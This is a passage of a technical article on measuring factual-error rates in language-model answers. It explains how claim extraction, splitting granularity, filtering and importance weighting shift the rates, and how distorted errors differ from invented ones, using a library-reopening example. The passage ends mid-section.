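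DnDScore uses a single prompt, which Wanner and colleagues call DnD, to make a model list the small claims in an answer and write a fuller version of each. The judge receives the reference document, the small claim and the fuller version, and decides only whether the small claim is true. The fuller version shows the judge who or what a word like "he" refers to.

The test used biographies by 12 models from the FActScore data. The judge marked 35.9% of claims as supported when it saw only the small claims, and 51.6% when it also saw the fuller versions. Its verdict changed for 17% of claims, nearly always from false to true. Many of the claims first marked false may therefore have been correct claims that the judge couldn't identify.

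The higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because a model writes the added context and may get it wrong. In one of their examples, the judge rejected the claim that Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family. The name also fits a medieval prince of Galicia, among others. The judge accepted a fuller version that called him a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law, so the context identified the right man, but the judge accepted a false statement about him.

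Adding context to a claim can also expose an error. The judge accepted "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" but rejected the claim when it included the name of the sitcom, in which Perry was not the lead.

### How extraction goes wrong

Extraction errors count for or against the assistant because the rate doesn't separate them from the assistant's own errors. Even a labeller who judges every claim correctly may be judging claims the assistant never wrote.

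Splitting an answer into claims can leave some of them out. In one answer, Copilot wrote that Google's policy of letting staff spend 20% of their time on their own projects led to the creation of Gmail, Google News and Google Maps. Metropolitansky and Larson had a model list each piece of information in that sentence. The list included the claims that the policy had led to popular products and that Gmail was one of Google's most popular products, but not the claim that the policy had led to Gmail. Someone checking only the listed claims would miss an error in that one.

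Extractors also add details that aren't in the text. One produced a statement about "NASA's Curiosity rover" from a passage that didn't mention NASA, though the added detail is true. Another passage reported that some critics disliked the Eiffel Tower, and the extracted claim placed those critics at the 1889 World's Fair, which may well be false.

*MedRAGChecker* (2026), which presents a fact-checker for medical answers, found claims that were absent from the answer in three of 50 extracted lists. The paper treats this problem as partly mitigated because the next stage flags such claims as unsupported. But in an error rate, those flags count against an assistant that never made the claims. Telling the extracting model not to add anything may not be enough. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), four models rewrote citizens' contributions to a public consultation to make them clearer, and 72% of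 their errors were added analysis or conclusions, even when the instructions forbade additions.

Dropping a hedge or an attribution when splitting an answer changes the assistant's claim. An answer about relativity mentioned "Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed", and the model splitting the answer listed the constant speed as a separate fact. Metropolitansky and Larson count this as an error because it turned a statement about Einstein into one about light. This is arguable, since calling something a "recognition" implies that it is true. The error would be clear if the answer had said "belief" instead.

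A model can also correct a false detail while copying it. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives an example in which the assistant makes a false statement about the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the extractor replaces it with a date of birth that the judge accepts, the assistant's error is not counted. This is a particular risk in the library conversation, because an extractor that reads the earlier turns to find out what "it" means will also see the correct figure of £1.2 million in the notice. Rashkin and colleagues guard against a similar problem by hiding the source document until annotators have expanded the answer.

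Finally, a claim may be mistaken for one about someone else with the same name. "Miller has been described as an architect" could come from a sentence calling Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search might find a John Miller who designs buildings and confirm the claim using evidence about the wrong man. Adding context to a claim can also mix up two people. In one of Wanner and colleagues' examples, the expanded version of a claim about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera gave him another wrestler's real name, and the judge rejected a correct statement about his career.

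The checklist below shows how these errors apply to the library. The percentages are for the assistant's first answer, in which three of the five claims were wrong.

| Error | Library example | Effect on the error rate | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim lost | The children's wing is missing from the list | Falls from 60% to 50% | Tick off each phrase of the answer against the list |
| Claim added | "The work finished on time" appears, with no support in the notice | Rises to 66.7% | Find the exact words behind each claim |
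| Hedge or attribution dropped | In the third answer, "may have a café" becomes "has a café" | Rises, because a guess becomes an invented claim | Look for words such as "may", "about" and "according to" in the answer, and check that they survive |
| False detail corrected | £2.1 million becomes £1.2 million | Falls to 40% | Compare every name, date and number with the answer |
| Namesake | "The Harlow library" leads a search to the one in Harlow, Essex | Could go either way | Keep the full name, and read the page the judge relied on |

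### How accurate extraction is

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extractors on the Copilot answers, using GPT-4o to extract and grade the claims. The fourth, VeriScore, tries to extract only verifiable claims.

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the answer | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
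| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

Almost all of VeriScore's claims are faithful to the answer, but they miss 44% of its checkable details. Claimify best balances faithfulness and coverage, though its own designers devised the test. Replacing GPT-4o with Mistral Large reduced the share of faithful claims from 99.2% to 80.2% for VeriScore and from 99.0% to 95.4% for Claimify.

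The researchers also tested whether claims had lost important context. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if he was talking about electric cars on a podcast, a search might find him opposing regulation of something else. A model added all the missing context to each claim, and the researchers searched for evidence again. The verdict changed for roughly one claim in eight with every extractor. Missing context probably doesn't explain all of these changes, since a longer claim brings up different search results and is harder to confirm in full.

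Huang's DecMetrics scores a list of claims automatically in three ways. *Completeness* is a trained model's estimate of the probability that the claims together cover the original text. *Correctness* is the share of claims that the original supports. *Semantic entropy* measures how little the claims overlap. The program groups claims that imply one another, takes each group's share *p* of the list, and calculates −Σ *p* log *p*. The five claims from the first library answer form five groups, which gives 1.61 with natural logarithms. If two of the five had been equivalent, the result would be 1.33. An extractor that returned the whole answer as one claim would get perfect scores on the first two measures and zero on the third.

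Entropy also rises with the number of claims, so it's useful only for comparing different splits of the same answer. The model behind the scores was 99.1% accurate on Huang's own test data. The faulty examples in that data had pieces missing, or paired a text with a claim from a different part of the same Wikipedia summary. These faults are much cruder than a missing "may". The model was 72.0% accurate on MultiNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another.

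Even with careful instructions, a model can extract claims that can't be checked. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, used a five-step extraction that resolves pronouns, restores missing times and causes, adds presuppositions, and ends by checking that each claim is verifiable. They ran it with a small model, Llama 3 8B, on answers to questions about rumours from Japanese social media. Of the 1,913 claims extracted, 175 (9.1%) were still opinions or other statements that nobody could evaluate. The researchers generally applied this label only when all three annotators chose it, so the count is conservative.

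The best published result comes from Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated its answer, so 99.8% were faithful. Another 13 (3.2%) were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text, and Gemini failed to extract three other claims.

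The answers were biographies and short factual texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Such texts mostly make plain statements about one named subject and never refer to an earlier turn, so they are easier to split than a conversation. Also, 15 answers are too few to show how often rarer problems occur.

Even 3.2% matters when the assistant is accurate. Suppose it gets 40 of 1,000 claims wrong, an error rate of 4%. If the judge also rejects 32 correct claims because they contain an unexplained "he" or "it", the measured error rate is 7.2%. Evaluators comparing accurate assistants should check a sample of claims from their own conversations by hand, including many that the judge rejected.

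## How the splitting changes the rate

Even if the splitter copies every claim faithfully, the evaluator still has to decide how small the claims should be. The assistant's first answer about the library has two factual sentences, and both contain an error, so its error rate is 100% if the evaluator counts sentences. The rate is 60% if the evaluator counts the five claims instead. Separating out the details gives nine smaller claims, or pieces, and lowers the rate to 44%.

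| Piece | Which of the five claims it comes from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The library is reopening | Reopening date | Right |
| The reopening is on 3 March | Reopening date | Right |
| The library had a refurbishment | Cost | Right |
| The refurbishment cost £2.1 million | Cost | Wrong |
| The city council put money towards it | Funding | Right |
| The council paid the whole cost | Funding | Wrong |
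| The library has a children's wing | Wing | Wrong |
| The children's wing is new | Wing | Wrong |
| The library will open six days a week | Opening days | Right |

All three counts use the same answer, the same notice and the same standard for marking something wrong. The rate falls because the two distorted claims were partly true. There was a refurbishment and the council did help to pay for it, so the finer split gives the assistant credit for both. The invented wing has no true part, so splitting it only turns one wrong claim into two.

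### When the rate stays the same

Let *W* be the number of wrong pieces and *R* the number of right ones, so that the error rate is *W* / (*W* + *R*). Suppose a finer split produces *a* times as many wrong pieces and *b* times as many right ones. The new rate is *aW* / (*aW* + *bR*). Setting the two rates equal gives *a*(*W* + *R*) = *aW* + *bR*, which reduces to *aR* = *bR*. So if the answer contains both right and wrong pieces, the rate stays the same only when *a* equals *b*, rises when *a* is larger, and falls when *b* is larger.

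Splitting the answer into nine claims instead of five raises the number of wrong claims from three to four (*a* = 1.33) and the number of right claims from two to five (*b* = 2.5). The error rate falls because the number of wrong claims grows by a smaller factor.

In practice, *a* and *b* need not be equal, because they depend on how an assistant writes. Splitting a long sentence that is correct except for one date will produce several correct pieces. An invented anecdote full of names and places will produce a dozen wrong ones.

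The way answers are split into claims can therefore reverse the ranking of two assistants that write differently. Suppose system A describes the library in five short sentences. Four are correct, and the fifth lists a café, a cinema and a roof garden, none of which are in the notice. System B writes three sentences. Two are long and correct, with three facts in each, and the third includes an invented café.

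| | Wrong sentences | Rate | Wrong pieces | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 of 5 | 20.0% | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| System B | 1 of 3 | 33.3% | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |

A is more accurate by sentence and B by piece. Counting by piece seems fairer here, since A contains three inventions and B contains one. But if A's bad sentence had instead contained "a new children's wing on the first floor", the same splitter could have produced three wrong pieces from what most readers would call a single invention.

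### The same biographies, split six ways

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure this effect directly, in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. They took the biographies that Min and colleagues had released with FActScore, 500 from each of 12 models, and varied only the splitter, keeping the biographies, evidence and judge the same.

Five of their six splitters were prompts for a language model. Three of the prompts came from earlier papers, and a fourth added a grammatical analysis of each sentence. The researchers wrote the fifth, R-ND, themselves, based on Bertrand Russell's idea that complex facts are built from simple ones. Each of its pieces should give one property of one thing or one relation between two things. The sixth splitter, PredPatt, is a program that splits sentences by their grammar, and a model then tidies the wording.

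*DecompScore*, introduced to compare the splitters, is the average number of pieces per biography that the original sentence supports. The last column below is the FActScore, where higher means more accurate.

| Splitter | Pieces per biography | Supported by the sentence (DecompScore) | Supported by the evidence (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-ND | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| Chen et al. prompt | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
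| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |

The same text scores from 24.1% to 35.3% depending on how it is split. Most of that range comes from PredPatt, and without it the range is 2.3 points. PredPatt splits text poorly. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". WiCE and R-ND give the same average, although R-ND produces more than twice as many pieces.

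Despite that agreement, switching from WiCE to R-ND lowers GPT-4's score from 54.8% to 51.1% and raises that of Alpaca 13B, a much weaker model, from 35.1% to 38.9%. The gap between the two models shrinks from almost 20 points to about 12. How finely the methods split the text may not fully explain these changes. FActScore penalizes very short answers and measures their length in pieces, so a coarse splitter could trigger the penalty for Alpaca's biographies, which WiCE cut into only 11 pieces on average.

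Some rankings also reversed. GPT-4 beat ChatGPT with every splitter except PredPatt. Vicuna 7B beat Vicuna 13B with most splitters, but lost with PredPatt and with a version of the FActScore prompt that had fewer worked examples. When Wanner, Ebner and colleagues discarded pieces that the original sentence didn't support, Vicuna 13B won every time. With the WiCE prompt, this filter removed only about 0.2 pieces per biography, yet Vicuna 13B's score rose from 31.8% to 41.3%. The most likely reason is that the filter also removed refusals such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", which the splitters had treated as ordinary text.

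The researchers prefer R-ND because of its high DecompScore and their own reading of its output. DecompScore alone would be a weak guide, since a splitter that listed every supported piece twice would double its score. Some of the other splitters do something close to this by building up a statement in stages, such as "he was a pilot", "he was the Command Module Pilot" and "he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11". If the man was never a pilot, that one mistake counts as three wrong pieces.

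There is also no obvious point at which to stop splitting. In a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death on 29 April 1980, none of the six splitters separated the day, month and year. If they had, a wrong year would count as one error in three claims instead of one error in one. People and models stop at different points. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those 66.

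Newer splitters differ even more in how many claims they produce. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) ran three splitters on the same 200 long answers by GPT-4. RefChecker, which writes each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, produced 5,198 claims, while VeriScore produced 10,686. Their own splitter, TriQua, produced 10,032, or 15,216 if details such as dates count separately. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) conclude that claim-level results from different splitting policies aren't interchangeable, even when the rest of the scoring is similar.

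### Whether splitting helps the judge

Splitting also affects whether the labels are right. A small claim should be easier to check than a long paragraph, but each additional claim is another chance to lose context or find the wrong evidence.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) tested this on texts that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. An automatic checker scored each text whole or in pieces, and the researchers combined the pieces' scores into one verdict. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of the checker's accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts, so guessing gives 50%.

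| Texts | Checker | Whole | VeriScore's pieces | FActScore's pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Statements from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three checkers, only partly fits this pattern. It did much worse with FActScore, which splits each answer into nine pieces, but slightly better with VeriScore, which splits it into about five.

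They explain the trade-off with a formula. Let *A* be the checker's accuracy on a text of a given complexity, *e* the chance that a search for evidence on the whole text goes wrong, and *E* the combined chance of an error from splitting and from all the separate searches. The gain from splitting is then

*A*(pieces) × (1 − *E*) − *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*).

With made-up values of 5% for *e* and 15% for *E*, splitting raises overall accuracy from 57% to about 64% for a weak checker that is 60% accurate on whole texts and 75% accurate on pieces. It lowers overall accuracy from about 86% to 81% for a strong checker that is 90% and 95% accurate, because that checker had little to gain from easier claims. Hu and colleagues didn't measure *e* or *E*, so the formula explains their results but an evaluator can't use it to decide in advance whether to split.

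They also had GPT-4o cut texts into a fixed number of pieces. For one-sentence texts, the F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) fell steadily from 0.94 for the whole text to 0.85 for nine pieces. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 at six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 at nine.

In *TriQua*'s tests on short claims with the evidence supplied, splitting did not raise the scores, even for a large 2026 model. That model scored 86.2 when it checked claims whole and 85.9 with the best splitter, while a smaller version scored 87.6 and 83.5. *MiniCheck* (2024) had already found that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4, at two to four times the cost. Splitting seems to need separate evidence for each piece to work. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), it improved accuracy when each piece had its own evidence,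 but could lower accuracy when every piece came with the same evidence for the whole claim.

These comparisons don't show whether the gain or loss comes from splitting or from differences in the instructions. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) gave judges the same inputs and similarly detailed instructions, and varied what, if anything, they split. Each judge marked an answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference text. It either split the answer into claims, read the answer whole against a list of criteria, split the *reference* and looked for each part in the answer, or split both.

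On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts, splitting the answer was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than reading it whole. Splitting the reference was the most accurate method. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, accuracy was 77.8% for splitting the answer, 85.0% for reading the answer whole and 97.5% for splitting the reference. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, splitting the answer was at least as accurate as reading it whole for all four judges, and about three points more accurate for two of them.

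The difference comes from how the labels treat incomplete answers. Half of the ASQA answers were correct but incomplete, and Zhang's labels marked them as partially supported. A list of the claims in an answer can't show what the answer leaves out. When Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers by hand, nine of the incomplete ones became "supported", and splitting the answer then beat reading it whole by one or two answers per judge. The ASQA result is therefore a reason not to judge completeness from a list of claims, but it doesn't count against splitting answers to measure a claim-level error rate, which doesn't include omissions either.

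### Publishing one splitter

The simplest remedy is for everyone to use the same splitter and publish it. The rule in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) has a clear stopping point. It separates parallel facts, so "Role available in Menlo Park and Seattle" becomes two claims, but it never separates a modifier or a condition from its main clause. This rule would probably keep the first sentence of the library answer whole, including its date, cost and funding. The answer would then have three claims, two of them wrong, for a rate of 67%.

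A shared rule for splitting answers into claims lets different laboratories compare results, but it requires deciding which details should be separate claims. If modifiers stay attached, one wrong detail makes the whole claim count as wrong. *TriQua* gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments". If only the year is wrong, a splitter that keeps the sentence whole counts one error in one claim. TriQua counts the population, the year and the exclusion separately, which makes one error in three claims.

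On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from scores based on human labels by 8.2 points on average, compared with 9.2 when one wrong detail made the whole claim count as wrong. But this comparison favours small units, because the human scores were also calculated as shares of small atomic facts.

A report should include the splitting instruction, the worked examples that came with it, and the name of the model that did the splitting. The examples matter because Wanner, Ebner and colleagues found that two differently worded instructions gave nearly the same pieces when they came with the same examples. Using a fixed splitter doesn't solve the problem of systems A and B, whose ranking depended on which splitter was used for both.

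### Removing trivial and repeated claims

Obvious statements lower the error rate just as repeated correct claims do. Suppose the library answer also said that there is a library, that it is on a street, that it has opening days, that it had been closed, and that its reopening has a date. The answer would then have three errors in ten claims, an error rate of 30%, which is half the original rate.

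Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, built a filter against this. It works between the splitter and the judge.

1. The evaluator lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person" or "X exists" for biographies.
2. A model estimates the probability *p* of each claim, given those statements. The claim's weight is −log *p*, so a claim with a probability of 0.9 weighs about 0.1 and one with a probability of 0.1 weighs 2.3. Claims that simply follow from the list drop out.
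3. A second model finds pairs of claims in which one implies the other.
4. A program picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight that contains no such pair, and only these go to the judge.

Jiang and colleagues trained two models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts. In the scores below, higher is again better.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
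| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 writing platitudes looks far more accurate than Mistral writing real biographies.

Core also undoes some of the effect of fine splitting. In the list of nine library pieces, for example, "The reopening is on 3 March" implies that the library is reopening, and the piece about the cost implies that there was a refurbishment. Keeping only the more informative piece of each pair brings the nine pieces back to five, three of them wrong, and the rate back to 60%. In their DnDScore experiments, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze found that Core reduced the output of all their splitting methods to an average of 19 to 25 claims per biography. Having similar numbers of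 claims removes one reason for the scores to differ, though they can still differ for other reasons.

Core adds a judgement about which claims are trivial, and that varies by subject. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues' examples of trivial claims include "X is famous", which is false of most people. The filter also lowers the scores of ordinary answers. On medical questions, the score for Mistral's normal answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, and the experiment can't show which figure is closer to the truth. Core relies on two more models, one to estimate probabilities and one to detect implications, and their mistakes affect the rate.

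### Weighting claims by importance

All the counts so far treat an error in a building's opening date and an error in its architect's middle name as equal. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of measures called VITAL. After the splitting, a model rates each claim's importance to the user's question as *vital*, *okay* or *less important*, without considering whether the claim is true. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that the evidence supports.

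In one test, a model changed the most important fact in each of the answers to 6,733 questions. One answer correctly called Geronimo a leader of the Apache, which the model changed to Sioux. For questions with a single answer, the change lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%, because the key fact was just one of about 22 claims. VITAL precision fell from 72.8% to 48.7%. For open-ended requests such as "Tell me about George Washington", VITAL precision fell only from 82.7% to 75.4%, not much more than FActScore did. A biography often has no single key fact, and the model labelled about 11 claims per answer as vital.

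A stricter version flags any answer with at least one wrong vital claim. It flagged 89.5% of the altered answers to single-answer questions, but also 45.0% of the originals. Some of those originals may have contained real errors, so the 45.0% isn't a false-alarm rate.

Weighting stops a long list of correct background facts from hiding a wrong answer. But the evaluator has to decide what the user wanted, and that decision can change the rate completely. If the friend only needs to know when to visit the library, the vital claims are the date and the opening days, and the error rate is 0%. If the question was what the work cost and who paid for it, both vital claims are wrong and the rate is 100%.

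Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues also consider giving every claim a numerical weight, but do not specify where the weights would come from. VITAL does not remove the effect of splitting, because a splitter can cut one vital claim into three just as it can any other claim.

### Reporting two segmentations

The evaluator can also publish the rate under both a coarse and a fine split, as in "three of five claims wrong (60%), or four of nine when every detail counts separately (44%)". Readers can then see how much the rate depends on the split, though publishing both doesn't make either number more correct. Publishing rates in pairs has some precedent. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), a test of systems that look up legal documents before answering, gives the claim-level and answer-level rates side by side. It reports both again with only contradicted claims counted as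 errors.

An evaluator can report error rates for two segmentations without doing twice the labelling. They can label the nine small pieces, record which larger claim each came from, and count a larger claim as wrong if any of its pieces is wrong. This gives the same three errors in five claims, and two in two sentences. The evaluator still needs to list any connection between pieces, such as the one between Google's policy and Gmail, as a separate piece, because the connection can be wrong even when all the other pieces are right.

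The two splits should differ substantially, because similar prompts will give similar rates and reveal little about how much the splitting matters. Even with very different splits, a third could give a rate outside the range of the first two. It also helps to choose both splits before seeing any results, since an evaluator could otherwise try several and publish the pair that makes a favourite system look best.

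If one assistant has the lower rate under both splits, the comparison probably doesn't depend on how the answers were split. If the order reverses, as it did for systems A and B, the evaluator shouldn't name a winner from the rates alone. The lists of wrong claims are more useful in that case, because they show that A invented a café, a cinema and a roof garden, while B invented only a café.

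## Telling a distorted claim from an invented one

Once an evaluator knows which claims are wrong, they can sort them by checking whether each one is an altered version of a statement in the reference. Those that are count as distorted, and the rest count as invented.

In the assistant's first answer about the library, the claims about the cost and the funding are altered versions of lines in the notice, but nothing in the notice resembles the claim about the new children's wing.

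A quick test is to try correcting the claim using only the reference. The evaluator can repair a distorted claim by restoring a detail from the reference, such as the figure "£1.2 million" or the qualifier "most of", but can only delete an invented one, because the reference contains nothing to replace it with.

*Halluverse-M^3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule formally. It treats a claim as a relation between named things, with attributes such as dates and amounts. A claim *aligns* with a reference statement if both concern the same fact or event and differ only by a local edit. In an aligned claim, a wrong name is an entity error, and a wrong relation or attribute is a relation error. A claim with either error is distorted. A claim that aligns with no reference statement is a "sentence-level" error, which corresponds to an invented claim.

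The researchers created the errors themselves, so they already knew which correct statement each one distorted. A model made one change of a chosen type to each correct answer or dialogue summary, and native speakers checked the result. The models being tested then saw both versions and had to name the type of error. GPT-4o did best, although it had also planted the errors. On English question answering, it identified 96.1% of entity errors, 86.7% of relation errors and 74.4% of sentence-level errors. On summaries, the figures were 90.1%, 79.0% and 67.6%. With a real answer, the evaluator has no correct version to compare it with and has to find the matching statement in the reference, if there is one.

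The same sentence can be distorted or invented, depending on the reference. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that describe videos, gives the example "The person is standing up". This output is distorted if the video shows the person sitting down, because the model has reversed something that happened, and invented if the person never changes position. Likewise, the claim about the children's wing would be distorted if the notice had mentioned a new children's corner.

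### Where other schemes draw the line

Many evaluators instead divide wrong claims into *contradicted* and *unsupported*. They check whether the reference rules the claim out, rather than whether the claim alters something in it. The two schemes often match, but a distorted claim can be unsupported and an invented claim can be contradicted. The last claim below is new, added for comparison.

| Claim | Altered version of a statement? | Ruled out by the notice? |
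|---|---|---|
| The refurbishment cost £2.1 million | Yes: distorted | Yes: contradicted |
| The city council paid for it | Yes: distorted | Not strictly: unsupported |
| There is a new children's wing | No: invented | No: unsupported |
| The library held a poetry evening in its reading room in February | No: invented | Yes: contradicted |

Readers may disagree about whether the notice contradicts the funding claim, because they may disagree about whether "most of it" rules out "all of it". They can still agree on whether the claim is an altered version of something in the notice, since they can point to the phrase that the assistant changed. The notice does rule out the poetry evening, because the building was closed in February, but it contains no statement about poetry or events that the assistant could have altered.

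Sorting errors into contradicted and unsupported claims can also put nearly all of them in one group. This happened in the conversations that students labelled for VISTA, where contradictions were rare.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, use a similar pair of categories for facts about the world. A *factual contradiction* conflicts with reliable, verifiable information. For example, one answer said that 19 EU member states use the euro, when the correct number was 20. A *factual fabrication* presents as fact something that does not exist or cannot be substantiated. Another answer named the "chromoflare device" as an important 20th-century invention, though no such device ever existed. Fabrication also covers overclaims, such as a disputed opinion presented as settled, but not a wrong name, date or number that merely contradicts a known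 fact.

These categories resemble distorted and invented claims, but they differ in two important ways. First, Liu and colleagues put errors about a supplied document in a separate category, *context inconsistency*, which includes both contradicted and unsupported claims. All three errors in the library answer would fall into it. Second, a claim can arguably be both a contradiction and a fabrication. If the architect's plans show no children's wing, the claim describes something nonexistent and conflicts with reliable evidence. This overlap doesn't break Liu and colleagues' method, because they ask about each type separately, but adding the two counts together could count some claims twice.

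Whole answers are even harder to sort because they can contain both types of error. FAVABench, one of their sources, consists of answers by ChatGPT and Llama in which people marked the errors. Their counts imply that 307 of its 460 answers contained at least one factual error, and 115 of those (37%) contained both types. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a set of Arabic answers, labels individual passages because one answer may combine a wrong name with a made-up source.

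Belikova and Rykov compared the labels in many such benchmarks and found that they correspond only loosely. RAGTruth separates "conflict" from "baseless information" and marks each as evident or subtle. FAVABench has six labels, including "invented" and "unverifiable", both of which resemble RAGTruth's "baseless information". TofuEval, which covers summaries of dialogues, has labels for errors of tense or modality and for "nuanced meaning shift". These errors distort the source without necessarily contradicting it. A percentage of "invented" claims from one benchmark therefore isn't comparable with a percentage of "baseless" claims from another.

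### Hard cases

The table below applies the rule to seven kinds of error. For two of the rows, suppose that the notice also said the library "may open on Sundays", and that the user had pasted in a second notice about a café at the Mill Lane library.

| Case | What the reference has | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | A cost of £1.2 million | The work cost £2.1 million | Distorted |
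| Swapped name | The city council paid for most of it | The county council paid for most of it | Distorted |
| Lost hedge | The library may open on Sundays | The library opens on Sundays | Distorted |
| Overgeneralisation | This library will open six days a week | All the town's libraries will open six days a week | Distorted |
| Two sources merged | A café at the Mill Lane library | The Harlow Street library has a café | Distorted |
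| Invented detail, real event | A reopening on 3 March | A brass band will play at the reopening | Invented |
| True but absent | Nothing on the location | The library is next to the station, as it really is | Invented, but true |

A claim with a *changed number* or a *swapped name* counts as distorted however large the change is. A cost of £40 million would still be distorted, because the notice gives a cost for the same work. The claim only has to keep enough of the original for the evaluator to identify the line it came from.

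A *lost hedge* is a distortion that the source doesn't contradict. If the source says a library may open on Sundays and the answer says it will, the claim could still be true, and the evaluator can repair it by restoring "may". The same applies to a lost attribution, as when "the builders say the work is finished" becomes "the work is finished".

*Overgeneralisation* stretches a statement beyond its original scope. In an example from *HalluHard*, a court ruled on whether the spelling "Fish-Fri" was merely descriptive, and the assistant credited the court with a broader rule about puns and double meanings. The benchmark's AI judge accepted the claim, but a human annotator rejected it as going beyond the opinion. The claim is distorted because the evaluator can point to the passage it came from and narrow the claim to match.

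A claim that *merges two sources* can often still be matched to one statement, as the rule requires. The café claim, for example, is the Mill Lane notice with the wrong library's name. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in reviews of scientific papers, has a separate category for such merging, called "false concatenation". For videos, Huang and colleagues count merging two people or two scenes as distortion. But if the assistant wrote that Mill Lane got its café *because* Harlow Street had closed, both facts would be correct and the claim would still be invented, because neither notice contains a connection that could have been altered.

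An invented detail attached to a real event is easy to mislabel, because much of the sentence may be true. The evaluator should look for a counterpart to the wrong part. The notice doesn't mention music, so the brass band is invented, even though the reopening is real. If the notice had promised a string quartet, the band would be a distortion. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "fabricated entity", which doesn't exist at all, from a "fictional attribution", which is made-up information about something real. Both are invented claims under the rule.

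A *true statement absent from the source* counts as invented when the answer is judged as a report of that source. The evaluator should record separately that the statement is true, so that readers can exclude harmless additions. FaithBench, another of the benchmarks that Belikova and Rykov examined, has a "benign" label for acceptable additions and alterations.

The rule works less well when claims are checked against the whole world, because almost any false claim resembles some true one. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model is asked to name three pre-trained language models and answers BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF. TF-IDF is a real technique for weighting words, but it isn't a pre-trained model. Xu and colleagues label this error a failure to recall a fact and replace TF-IDF with RoBERTa, although dozens of other models would have been equally good corrections. In such checks, an evaluator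 should call a claim distorted only if it gets a specific fact wrong, such as the number of countries that use the euro.

### Splitting can remove a distortion

Dividing a claim into smaller pieces can change its type. Suppose the assistant writes, "The mayor announced that the library will open six days a week." The announcement came from the library, so this is an altered version of a statement in the notice, with the wrong speaker. A splitter might turn it into two pieces:

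- The library will open six days a week. (correct)
- The mayor made an announcement. (no counterpart in the notice)

The distorted claim is now split into a correct piece and one that appears invented, so an assistant that often misattributes statements could look as though it makes things up.

Splitting a claim doesn't always change its label. If a splitter divides the claim about the cost into "There was a refurbishment" and "The refurbishment cost £2.1 million", the false piece still corresponds to the figure in the notice, so it remains distorted. The label changes when the false piece loses the words that linked it to the reference. An evaluator can prevent this by labelling the claim before splitting it, or by recording the larger claim each piece came from and using that claim's label.

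### Real references with unsupported content

*HalluHard* separates bad references from content that a real reference doesn't support, though it doesn't sort claims into distorted and invented. The distinction it makes shows why one combined rate can be uninformative.

The benchmark has 250 opening questions each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After each reply, a model playing the user writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far, for three turns in total. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources in the answer. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 conversations from each area except coding and sampled five claims per reply, or at most 1,500 claims for each model in each area.

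The judge works in four steps:

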